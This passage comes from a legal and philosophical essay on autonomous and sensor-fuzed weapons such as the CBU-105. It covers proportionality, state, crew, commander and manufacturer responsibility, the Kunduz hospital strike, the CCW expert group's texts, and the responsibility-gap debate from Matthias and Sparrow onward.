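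If the whole release is judged as one attack, the value of destroying a large enough target could outweigh the harm of hitting almost any single bus. The separate duty to minimise harm limits this danger. If the crew could move the aim point away from the bus and still destroy most of the column, it would have to do so, whether the release counts as one attack or several.

Sari also argues that nobody can fully assess proportionality until the weapon has selected a target, because both the harm and the advantage depend on the target and its surroundings. The wording of Article 57 suggests otherwise. It requires people to refrain from *deciding to launch* an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, so they must forecast the harm before launch. A forecast can cover several possible targets, as the figures for the bus do, but whoever makes it needs to know roughly what is on the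 road.

### The rival views applied to the column

The entries below are inferences from each side's general argument.

| Version | ICRC | Sari | Lieblich and Benvenisti |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lawful if no civilian vehicle is likely to trigger a warhead | Lawful, since people have verified the group | Probably lawful if judging the group is enough |
| B | Unlawful if civilian traffic may have replaced the column | The crew must look again if it can | Doubtful without a second look |
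| C | Unlawful on a road that civilians use | Unlawful unless the sensors can verify well enough by themselves | Unlawful |

The ICRC's approach would seem to forbid the attack in Version A if the crew can see a lorry among the tanks and knows that the sensor fires at one lorry in five, because a civilian vehicle could then reasonably be expected to trigger a strike. Most governments would probably weigh one lorry against the column and allow the attack.

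In B, the duty to keep information current matters more than the date of the attack. Danish and Norwegian manuals require forces to keep reassessing a target until they attack, even after it has been put on an approved list. If forces lose sight of a person they plan to attack, Norway's manual also requires them to identify that person again. It would be sensible to apply the same rule to a column that nobody has watched for 20 minutes. A crew with a drone overhead therefore breaches Article 57 if it releases the munition without checking the column. A crew without a drone may have done everything feasible to verify the target, but it must still decide whether the information it has justifies an attack.

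The national standards of certainty help with that decision. In the invented example above, 97 per cent of the objects struck in A were military, 82 per cent in B and 37 per cent in C. Norway's standard of "more likely than not" would allow A and B but exclude C. "Reasonable certainty" might well exclude B too. The crew in B would have expected the same figure as in A, but in law it is judged on the information reasonably available, including the age of the report.

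### Whether a short search closes the gap

Selecting individual targets after activation is more obviously a problem for loitering munitions than for the CBU-105. A CBU-105 searches a few hectares for a few seconds, so whatever people verified at release should still be true when the warheads fire. Sari cites a similar distinction by Daniele Amoroso, who considers a proportionality assessment at the planning stage adequate only for weapons that do not loiter and carry out planned attacks on chosen targets.

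A calculation supports part of this claim. Suppose one civilian lorry a minute drives along the road at 60 km/h. Each takes 24 seconds to cross the stretch that the bomb covers, so an average of 0.4 lorries are there at any moment. A search lasting a few seconds will scan little more than that. If the bomb mistakenly strikes one in five of the lorries it scans, the expected number of mistaken strikes is about 0.08. A munition that searched the same stretch for two and a half hours would scan about 150 lorries, so it would need an error rate of about one in 1,900 to have the same expected number of mistaken strikes.

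The short search therefore greatly reduces the risk, but a risk of 0.08 still means roughly one mistaken strike for every twelve bombs. With one lorry every ten minutes, it would be one for every 125 bombs. A crew can therefore call the gap negligible only on a quiet road.

A short search also helps only if it follows a recent check, because it leaves less time for that check to go out of date. A has a recent check, B has one only if the crew looks again, and C has none.

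A longer search does not always lead to more mistaken strikes. A Harpy searching for air-defence radars for hours could make fewer than a CBU-105 searching a busy road for a few seconds, because few civilians operate such radars.

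## Legal responsibility for a mistaken strike

Suppose a crew releases a CBU-105 at an enemy column, and one of the forty warheads destroys a civilian lorry and kills its driver. Most of the law on responsibility depends on what people knew before release and what they did about it. Any of three crews might have caused this death:

- The crew that knew had seen civilian lorries among the tanks and released the bomb anyway.
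- The crew that ignored a warning had heard by radio that civilian lorries might be on the road, and did not look.
- The careful crew had just looked and seen only tanks. Engineers had tested the sensor well and told the crew its error rate, which was low. The lorry was under some trees, and the sensor mistook it for a tank.

The table gives the likely results. The rows on the crew and the commander cover cases governed by the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC).

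| Who might answer | The crew that knew | The crew that ignored a warning | The careful crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Responsible if the lorries were the target, or the harm was excessive or avoidable | Responsible if the crew could have looked | Probably not responsible |
| The crew | Guilty if it meant to hit the lorries, or knew the harm would be clearly excessive | Disputed, probably not guilty | Not guilty |
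| A commander who failed to control the crew | Guilty only if the crew committed a crime | Doubtful, for the same reason | Not guilty |
| The maker | Very unlikely to pay | Very unlikely to pay | Very unlikely to pay, although the sensor erred |

### The state

A state is responsible for an act if the act counts as its own and breaches one of its obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out this test in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts generally accept as customary law.

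The first half of the test is easy to meet. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". A 1907 Hague convention has almost the same sentence, so the rule does not depend on a state having joined the Protocol. It applies even if the crew disobeyed orders. The crew's release of the bomb is already an act of the state, so nobody has to decide whether a warhead can "act". According to Digital Watch, the CCW expert group agreed in 2022 that every internationally wrongful act involving autonomous weapons entails the responsibility of the state.

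It is harder to decide whether an honest mistake is a breach. Article 91 requires compensation only from a party that "violates" the rules. The Protocol also says that civilian objects "shall not be the object of attack", which could mean that any attack on a vehicle that turns out to be civilian is a violation. A more lenient reading, under which a state is not in breach if it did everything feasible to verify the target, seems better. The duty to verify extends only to what is feasible, and it would have little point if a state that had met it were still in breach. No court has settled the matter for a weapon that finds its own target.

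The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral body, took a similar approach in 2004. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft had attacked the airport at Mekele in Ethiopia, and some of their cluster bombs fell around a school. The commission decided that Eritrea had not targeted the neighbourhood deliberately, but held it liable because it had not taken all feasible precautions. By the same reasoning, a state whose crew had ignored a warning would have to pay for the lorry, even if nobody proved that the crew wanted to hit civilians.

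The state might also be liable if the crew knew about the lorries. If the lorries would have driven clear of the tanks within half a minute, the crew should have waited. If they were travelling with the column and the crew could not strike the tanks separately, liability depends on proportionality, and the harm to one lorry would probably not outweigh the military advantage of destroying a column of tanks.

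A state can be responsible for a mistaken strike because of the combined failings of different people. Suppose the testing office knew that the sensor fired at one lorry in five but never told the crew. The crew may have done everything it could, but the state as a whole did not. Criminal liability cannot be built from several people's small failings in this way. If the crew was careful and nobody else failed either, the lorry driver's family probably has no right to compensation.

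Even where the state is liable, the family may find it hard to collect compensation. Claims under Article 91 normally pass between governments. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, and in a 1996 settlement the United States paid $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting liability. Relatives who sue on their own usually fail. In 2009 a German colonel called in an American air strike on two fuel tankers in northern Afghanistan, killing many civilians. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the relatives' claims in 2016, holding that German law on official liability did not cover the armed forces' combat operations abroad.

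### The crew and the mental element

Article 8 of the Rome Statute contains three war crimes that might apply to the strike on the lorry. The first is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, and the second is intentionally directing one against civilian objects. The third is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the military advantage. Only the first also applies in civil wars.

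Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge, unless the Statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges in the cases of Jean-Pierre Bemba (2009) and Thomas Lubanga (2014) interpreted the quoted phrase to mean virtual certainty.

The crew that knew lorries were present is therefore not automatically guilty, because it did not necessarily know that a warhead would hit one. At the earlier example's invented error rate of one in five, a single lorry has a 20 per cent chance of being struck. The chance that the bomb strikes at least one lorry is about 89 per cent with ten lorries (1 − 0.8¹⁰) and almost 99 per cent with twenty. The crew can thus be nearly certain of hitting a lorry only on a busy road, although each driver runs the same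 risk.

Even certainty would not prove that the crew directed its attack at civilians, because the crew was aiming at the tanks. A prosecutor would have to charge the third crime and show that the expected harm was clearly excessive. The case would be much simpler if the crew had known that only lorries were on the road, because there would then have been no military target and the crew could hardly say that the sensor selected the lorry.

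Judges can also infer intent from the choice of weapon. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, of crimes that included firing rockets with cluster warheads at Zagreb. The city contained military targets, but the judges found that the rockets could not hit specific targets from that range, and treated this as evidence of an attack on civilians. The CBU-105 is far more accurate, so judges would need facts like those in version C of the column case to draw a similar inference. In that version, the road is full of civilian traffic and the crew knows how often the sensor mistakes lorries for tanks.

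The crew that ignored a warning was reckless because it consciously took an unjustified risk. Lawyers disagree on whether recklessness is enough for the crime of attacking civilians. In 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslav tribunal held that "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I covers recklessness but not negligence. Those who want the ICC to follow that ruling can argue that Article 8 of the Rome Statute describes the same offence and sets its own mental element, which Article 30 allows. The opposing argument is that the Statute's drafters wrote "intentionally" instead of "wilfully" and left recklessness out of Article 30. The second argument looks stronger on the wording alone.

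Marta Bo examines the war crime of attacking civilians in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in Light of the Mens Rea of the War Crime of Attacking Civilians in the ICC Statute* (2021). People who deploy such weapons will often risk killing civilians without wanting to or being sure that they will. If the crime excludes recklessness and its relative in continental law, *dolus eventualis* (foreseeing a result as possible and accepting it), it does not cover much of this behaviour. Bo's analysis is more useful than the general complaint that a machine has no guilty mind, because it traces the difficulty to the definition of a crime, which judges can interpret and states can amend.

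The usual reply to that complaint is to blame whoever decided to use the weapon, though *Warfare* concedes that this can be unfair when the machine behaves unpredictably. The reply justifies blaming a crew that ignored a warning, at least if recklessness is enough for guilt, but not a careful crew that made a mistake of fact. Under Article 32 of the Statute, such a mistake excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. This seems right, since it is hard to say what the careful crew should have done differently.

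National law may also apply to a mistaken strike, alongside international criminal law. A national military court may be able to convict a crew of negligence or of failing in its duty, and American military law includes an offence of negligent dereliction. National courts are especially important because the United States and Saudi Arabia, which have both acknowledged using the CBU-105, are not members of the International Criminal Court.

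### The commander

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. The prosecution must show that the commander had effective control over them, knew or "should have known" about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

A commander answers for crimes committed by subordinates. The officer who sent a warhead cannot be treated as its commander, because a warhead has no intent and cannot commit a crime. Nor can the officer discipline it or hand it over for trial. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS takes the same position, stating that the law of war "imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines".

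The aircrew are subordinates, so Article 28 applies to what they do. Under its "should have known" standard, a commander can be guilty through something close to negligence, but only if the crew first committed a crime, which requires intent. If the crew that ignored a warning is not guilty, neither is a commander who should have known that its members never checked. A commander who personally ordered the attack can be guilty on the separate ground of ordering a crime, which depends on the commander's own knowledge.

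Commanders have other duties even when nobody has committed a crime. Article 87 of the Protocol requires them to make sure that their forces know the rules, and to prevent and report breaches. They must also take account of earlier errors. If a drone films a warhead destroying the lorry after the careful crew's release, and the commander orders the same attack the next day without asking why the sensor failed, the commander has ignored a warning. An accident can excuse the first error, but it is a much weaker excuse if the error is repeated.

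### Designers, makers and reviewers

The careful crew's strike went wrong because of the sensor, which other people had built and approved. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes the American position as leaving accountability with commanders, operators and "those who design or approve the systems", but in practice the law rarely holds designers or approvers responsible.

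Criminal law fails to hold a munition's designers responsible mainly because of its requirements on intent. The Rome Statute punishes someone who helps with a crime only if they did so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who set the munition's limits on heat and shape in the 1980s did not do so to help destroy a lorry decades later, in a war that had not yet begun. Many people also shared the work, and each may have done a reasonable job.

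These obstacles are smaller for a weapon whose makers update it during a war. If the programmers of the Russian V2U deliberately included civilian vehicles among its targets, they made that choice in wartime and could foresee the victims. They would be much more directly involved in the crime than the designers of the CBU-105, and perhaps more than whoever launched the drones.

A civil claim against the maker does not require criminal intent, but American courts have made such claims very difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the maker warned the government of any dangers known only to the maker. A sensor that fires at one lorry in five could meet all three conditions if the Pentagon had accepted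 that error rate.

In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner sued the government and companies that helped build the cruiser's air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims against the government because US law bars suits arising from combat, and it applied the same reasoning to the companies. Textron's spokesman made much the same argument about Yemen. That argument is reasonable when a crew misuses a sound weapon, but much less so when the weapon fails despite the crew's care.

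Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. A careless review can put the state in breach, but the treaty creates no penalty for the lawyer who signed the review. Most states do not publish their reviews, so careless ones are hard to discover.

Reviewers may also find it harder to identify what they are reviewing if the weapon is a loose network of sensors and software. Different components may find, validate and attack a target depending on the circumstances, so Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination makes up the weapon. If such a network struck the lorry, several reviewers might each have approved a part without any of them approving the combination that failed.

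### The hospital at Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. According to the US military's investigation, the crew was looking for a building about 400 metres away that Taliban fighters had seized. The aircraft had moved off its usual course to avoid a possible missile, and the coordinates it had received led its sensors to an open field. The crew, rather than a sensor, then chose a large building nearby that roughly matched a description from Afghan forces.

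When the gunship later moved closer, its aiming system pointed to the correct building, but the crew continued to rely on the description. The hospital was on a no-strike list that the crew had not been able to load before take-off. Headquarters received the hospital's coordinates about a minute before the gunship fired but did not notice that they belonged to a hospital.

The investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict and their rules of engagement, but concluded that this was not a war crime because nobody knew the building was a hospital. The military disciplined sixteen people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command. Nobody faced criminal charges. The United States offered condolence payments of $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an independent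 international inquiry, which needed the consent of the American and Afghan governments and did not receive it.

Kunduz resembles the case of the crew that ignored a warning; at Kunduz, the warning was in a database and at headquarters. People chose the building and watched it while they fired, but the legal outcome was much the same as it would probably be for the lorry. The requirement of intent ruled out a war crime, several people shared the failings, and the state investigated itself and decided what to pay. Most of the accountability problem therefore exists even when no sensor selects the target.

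The main difference is in the evidence. Investigators at Kunduz had recordings from the gunship and could ask the crew why it chose that building. After a CBU-105 strike, they could ask the crew why it released the bomb, but they would have no record of why the warhead fired at the lorry. Human selection does not always leave better evidence, because witnesses may stay silent. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45 per cent of American soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. A record kept by the munition would not depend on anyone's willingness to report a comrade, so the lack of evidence is partly a design choice.

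### Proposals to fill the gaps

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a civil remedy in *War Torts* (2016). A tort is a wrong remedied by payment instead of punishment. Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could commit serious violations of the law of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that the state using them should then pay. A second article with the same main title (2022) extends the idea to all weapons and to lawful attacks that harm civilians. Under the later version, the state would compensate the driver's family in all three variants, even the one with the careful crew.

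The extension answers the objection that the earlier version would be unfair because it would compensate a family hit by a sensor-fuzed warhead but not one hit by an ordinary shell. Another objection is that a rich state could treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. This objection is weaker if the payments are large. In the earlier example of a road with one lorry a minute, each bomb caused an average of 0.08 mistaken strikes. If every such strike killed one driver, payments of $6,000 would add $480 to the expected cost of a bomb, which no commander would notice, while payments of $1 million would add $80,000, which might make a better sensor look cheap.

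Proof is a more serious problem. A state that has to pay for every civilian it hits has a reason to hide its strikes, and a family with a burnt lorry may not be able to show whose weapon burned it. States that refuse a binding treaty on autonomous weapons are also unlikely to accept open-ended liability for every kind of weapon. Crootof's proposal would compensate victims better than the others, but it is unlikely to be adopted soon.

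In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) calls for rules that do not depend only on individual intent. The article describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in 2024. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI had identified the targets, and that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. According to a summary by the Asser Institute in The Hague, where Castellanos-Jankiewicz works, the proposal combines enforceable duties for states that deploy unpredictable weapons with liability for the companies that develop them.

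Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes too far, on this evidence, in calling the soldier who makes a deliberate choice an "obsolete legal fiction". Kokhanovskyy's remark describes a deliberate choice to kill whatever was in an area, and anyone who launched the swarm over a village believing it would do that would be easier to convict than any of the three CBU-105 crews. The case for holding companies liable is stronger, because a maker knows more than anyone else about its sensor's error rate and could reduce it. Makers would probably pass the cost on to the governments that buy from them, but liability might still be worthwhile if it led both sides to measure the error rate before signing a contract.

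*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is less ambitious. It recommends that states work out who must do what at each stage, from development to use, and what standard of conduct applies to each person. It also recommends making weapons traceable, so that investigators can connect what a system did to the people responsible for it. For the CBU-105, this could mean recording which version of the target profile was loaded, the test results, what the crew was told and when somebody last looked at the road.

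Such a record would help to distinguish the three crews, which may look identical from outside, but it cannot change what counts as a crime. Even a complete record might show only that the crew that ignored a warning was reckless, and the ICC might still have to acquit. Records also depend on a government willing to keep and disclose them.

Governments have made some non-binding promises of this kind. A document at a 2026 summit on military AI called for armed forces to record decisions so that accountability for automated weapons remains traceable. Only 35 of the 80 states represented signed it, and the United States and China did not, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*. An earlier American-led declaration on responsible military AI, also non-binding, has 54 endorsements, according to *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, a paper written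 to support a Canadian-led international working group on accountability.

### What the expert group agreed

The final report that the CCW expert group adopted in September 2026 includes measures on responsibility and accountability. The group developed them from the fifth part of its December 2025 draft, which contained four main points:

- States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions at all times, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This applies across the weapon's whole life cycle.
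- States must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control".
- States should provide understandable controls, instructions and training.
- States must act to prevent and suppress violations, and must have effective internal means of investigating and reporting incidents that may involve them.

The draft would help most in the case of the crew that ignored a warning, because a state would have to investigate that kind of strike. It created no new crime and no right to compensation, so the careful crew's victim would have no remedy beyond what existing law provides. The phrase about a human chain of command rules out blaming the machine, but does not specify which person in the chain is responsible.

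Delegates disagreed on how narrowly to assign responsibility. Panama argued that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if a weapon's operation leads to a war crime. Britain warned that focusing too narrowly on responsibility "at a single point in the lifecycle" would miss other kinds of governance and control, according to the United Nations transcript. Panama's approach suits criminal law, which needs a particular defendant, while Britain's suits state responsibility, which can cover the engineer, the reviewer and the crew together. Under Britain's approach, however, responsibility may be shared so widely that no individual is held accountable.

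Campaigners mostly wanted to keep the draft. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the sentence on machines and added that chains of command "will and must always be human". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged governments to keep the accountability measures. It also urged them to keep a separate paragraph under which a responsible chain of command would ensure that a human can assess whether an attack is lawful.

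On 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch revised the text. He told delegates that he had changed two of the later paragraphs to reflect states' differing obligations, and had cut one of them to its essence to avoid "interfering in internal matters". That was probably the paragraph on internal investigations. According to the United Nations transcript, Armenia welcomed that the revised draft kept human responsibility and a responsible human chain of command.

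In den Bosch also removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons, because some delegations would not accept the word "shall" and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal. The paragraph addressed states rather than companies, but it came closer than any other part of the text to addressing manufacturers. The group also dropped its reference to traceability, which SIPRI's approach depends on.

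According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the remaining text is not binding, and Russia refused at the Review Conference to accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report. Unless governments agree on rules about investigation, records or compensation, the driver's family has to rely on the existing law of state responsibility and on whatever investigation and compensation the state that released the bomb chooses to provide.

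## Moral responsibility and the responsibility gap

The careful crew whose CBU-105 killed a lorry driver probably committed no crime, and their state probably owes the driver's family nothing. The family may still ask who is morally responsible for the death. A responsibility gap arises when someone ought to answer for a harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Several philosophers argue that autonomous weapons create such gaps and that armies therefore should not use them.

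### Where the argument began

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about learning machines in general. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. For example, someone who lights a candle is responsible if it burns a house down, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

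A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement, because no manual can describe what it will do next. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The maker could not have predicted this, and the building's owner did not choose it.

Matthias's paper distinguishes several kinds of program. If people write out the rules, they can inspect and correct them. People can learn what a trained neural network does only by testing it, and if the network keeps learning in use, the test results also go out of date. The CBU-105 is closest to a program with written rules, while a drone with a fixed image classifier uses a network that has stopped learning. Matthias's argument applies fully only to networks that keep learning, and none of the weapons described so far is known to learn during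 a flight.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. In his example, an aircraft run by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who are surrendering. It makes no error. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it may want to frighten other soldiers. Sparrow asks whom a court should try, and argues roughly as follows:

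1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for each death in it.
2. The designers cannot fairly answer for this attack, because an autonomous weapon can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commander cannot, because the commander's orders did not determine what the weapon attacked.
4. The weapon cannot, because nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

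Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for accidents, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. But the premise is too strong if it means that someone must be to blame for each death, since nobody is to blame when a gust of wind carries a well-aimed shell off course. It is more plausible that someone must be able to explain the attack and accept that doing so is their responsibility.

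A careful CBU-105 crew can explain why it attacked a column of vehicles. If the munition uses a learned target profile, the crew can still explain the attack, but perhaps nobody can explain why the classifier mistook a lorry for a tank. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) reports an argument that demanding such an explanation may be a double standard, because people cannot always explain their own decisions either.

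Sparrow gives two reasons for the second premise. The first is that makers who tell buyers about a weapon's limitations pass the responsibility on to those buyers. The second is that once a weapon is autonomous, its makers are no more responsible for its actions than parents are for the actions of children who have left home. Only the first reason could apply to a weapon with fixed criteria, and only if the makers measured and disclosed its error rate, including how often its sensor triggers on lorries.

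The makers of a learned profile cannot foresee each mistake, but they can test how often mistakes occur and choose which kind to risk. Matthias describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer whose makers accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. In a weapon, a false alarm can kill someone, so whoever sets the threshold bears considerable responsibility.

On the third premise, Sparrow accepts that officers are responsible for existing weapons. He compares these weapons to long-range artillery, where whoever decides to fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target. His list of existing weapons includes the BAT, an American munition that finds tanks by their sound and is closely related to the CBU-105. So his argument is not a case against sensor-fuzed munitions, and he does not intend it as one.

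He also writes that commanders are not responsible once machines are "really choosing their own targets", by which he means choosing on the basis of their own beliefs, desires and values. A CBU-105 that picks five tanks out of twelve does not choose in this sense, because its heat sensor has no beliefs, desires or values. Neither does an image classifier, so the third premise is false for both. A commander who was not told about a classifier's error rate may have an excuse, but then the blame moves to whoever failed to measure or report it.

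The fourth premise is true of both kinds of munition. Sparrow argues that punishment requires a capacity to suffer, which munitions lack. The warhead is also destroyed when it detonates, so it could not be punished afterwards.

Sparrow argues that the responsibility gap arises with systems that fall between simple tools and full moral agents. He compares their use to the use of child soldiers, who can make decisions but cannot fully answer for them. Davidovic describes AI agents that break a commander's goal into sub-goals and reorder them as circumstances change. These agents are closer to that middle ground than any munition in the column case.

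### Tolerable risk

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller deny that the middle ground excuses anyone. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015), they point out that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. They argue that anyone who gives a dangerous task to a person or machine not competent to do it is negligent.

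One account explains responsibility for machines through a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system ought to have given its benefits, its cost and who bears the risk. For a bridge, engineers are responsible for building to that level and officials for checking that they did. A driver who takes a seven-tonne lorry over a bridge marked for five tonnes is responsible if it collapses. But if everyone did their part and a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, nobody is to blame.

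A single failure often cannot show whether a product is reliable enough. Simpson and Müller give the example of an anti-malarial drug that may acceptably cause hallucinations in one patient in a thousand. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug exceeds that rate, so somebody has to count the cases across many patients. Matthias had dismissed such figures because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work well does not guarantee that a particular lift will. That is true, but people constantly take responsibility for risks they know only as rates, as every gunner does when firing a shell.

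On this account, the careful crew's strike leaves a responsibility gap, though a smaller one than Sparrow describes. If the sensor was as reliable as it should have been and the crew used it properly, nobody is blameworthy for the driver's death. Someone may still owe compensation, as a drug company may for a rare side effect.

The remaining question is how reliable the weapon has to be. Civilians on the other side have not agreed to the risk, so one might argue that the weapon must be perfectly reliable. Simpson and Müller answer with a variation on an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected.

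| Policy | Effect on risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | Halves everyone's risk | 20 |
| F | Nearly removes the risk for 19 million people, but multiplies it by five for the other million | 11 |
| G | Removes the risk for half the people and halves it for the rest | 10 |

Policy F seems unfair even though it saves more lives than Policy E, because it sacrifices some people for others. Policy G is unequal but leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller compare a good autonomous weapon to Policy G, since the attacker's soldiers escape the risk and the enemy's civilians face less risk than before. They therefore require that the weapon endanger civilians less than an all-human force would, and as little as is technologically feasible. They think weapons that attack armoured vehicles could meet both conditions, because such vehicles have distinctive heat signatures and shapes.

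The first condition depends on what would have happened without the weapon. In version A of the column case, the crew might otherwise have dropped ordinary bombs on the column, which could have been more dangerous for a lorry driver among the tanks. In version C, hardly anyone would drop ordinary bombs on a road where nobody had seen a target. A lorry driver's risk there is close to zero without the sensor-fuzed munition and one in five with it, using the invented error rate from the earlier example. So the weapon fails the condition even if it is much more accurate than an ordinary bomb.

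Simpson and Müller compare whole forces rather than single attacks, so they could reply that the attack in C should count as part of an average. But they also require that an attacker be able to justify the risk to each person who bears it, and the driver in C gains nothing from the care a different crew took on another road.

Their account also requires someone to set the tolerance level for mistaken strikes. Neither the cluster munitions treaty nor American export policy sets one, so a government that has not set its own cannot say that a death was within tolerance.

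### Whether the weapon decides anything

Michael Robillard's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017) argues that a weapon either is a moral agent or is not, with no middle ground. If it is, it bears responsibility itself, and people may wrong it by reprogramming it or sending it to war. If it is not, responsibility falls on the people involved, depending on what they knew or should have known and what else they could have done. A death that no rational person could have foreseen is a genuine accident, no more troubling than any other equipment failure. His fuller paper, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), argues that it is incoherent to treat a weapon as making genuine decisions for which it is not responsible.

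Children don't fit this dichotomy, since a ten-year-old makes genuine decisions without being fully responsible for them. That matters little for a CBU-105 warhead, which is clearly not an agent. A bigger problem is that the careful crew made a kind of mistake that was foreseeable. Nobody could have known that this lorry would be hit, but the engineers knew that the sensor would sometimes fire at lorries. Simpson and Müller's account handles this better, because its test is whether the known risk was acceptable.

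A reader commented under Robillard's post that a practical gap may remain even if there is no philosophical one, because it can be very hard to work out who is responsible. This seems right for munitions that destroy themselves and leave no record of what their sensors detected.

*What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) also denies that these weapons make decisions, and describes them as carrying out their programmers' targeting decisions. This description would fit the Russian V2U if its programmers deliberately included civilian vehicles among its targets. The description fits the CBU-105 less well, since its designers did not decide to attack anything.

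Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders have more control than Sparrow and Matthias suppose. He proposes that people control an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, there is an order that would bring it about and it would not occur without that order. By this test, a CBU-105 crew controls whether forty warheads search a stretch of road, and therefore whether everyone on it is at risk, but not whether the third tank in a column there is hit, because a slightly different wind would carry the warheads elsewhere.

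The crew may be responsible for a death even though it controlled only the risk. A person who fires once into a crowd does not control who is hit, and few people would accept that as an excuse. Himmelreich claims only that control over the risk partly explains why a commander is responsible. Knowledge matters too. In versions A, B and C of the column case, the crews have exactly the same control over the bomb, but only the crew in A knows roughly how large a risk it is taking.

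More recently, Nathan Wood has argued that people can have meaningful control over a system that operates entirely outside their immediate control, as they do with simpler artefacts. Someone who sets an oven timer and leaves the kitchen, for example, still has control of the oven. The comparison works because people know what a timer does. With a learned profile, they would have to learn what it does from tests, or use the weapon only where mistakes could do little harm. Miller similarly argues that the unpredictability of self-learning weapons does not necessarily rule out their use under restricted conditions.

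### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions that a system must meet to be under human control:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, it would behave differently.
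- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to be near the weapon or to approve each strike. The "system" includes the people as well as the machine, so the conditions can apply to the crew and the CBU-105 together.

| Version | Tracking | Tracing |
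|---|---|---|
| A | Mostly met: the crew would hold off if the column were gone or full of lorries, but the warheads cannot respond to a surrender | Met if the crew knows the sensor's error rate |
| B | Not met unless the crew looks again, because it would release the bomb whether or not the column was still there | Met if the crew knows how old the report is |
| C | Poorly met: the warheads respond to heat and shape, and nobody checks who is on the road | Met if whoever ordered the attack understands what might match the profile |

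One of the two conditions can be met without the other. In B, the crew has poor control over what it attacks, but someone can still answer for that, because the crew knew its report was old and released the bomb anyway. Matthias describes a similar case in which a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, partly because signals take 20 minutes to arrive. He holds nobody responsible. But the technician, unlike a crew with a drone overhead, could not have got newer information.

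Whether a system meets the tracking condition can also depend on what its users know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a fuel gauge that always shows 10 per cent too much. The gauge is still useful to a crew that knows about the error, but it misleads a new crew that does not. Similarly, a crew that knows its sensor will trigger an attack on one lorry in five can wait until the lorries have passed.

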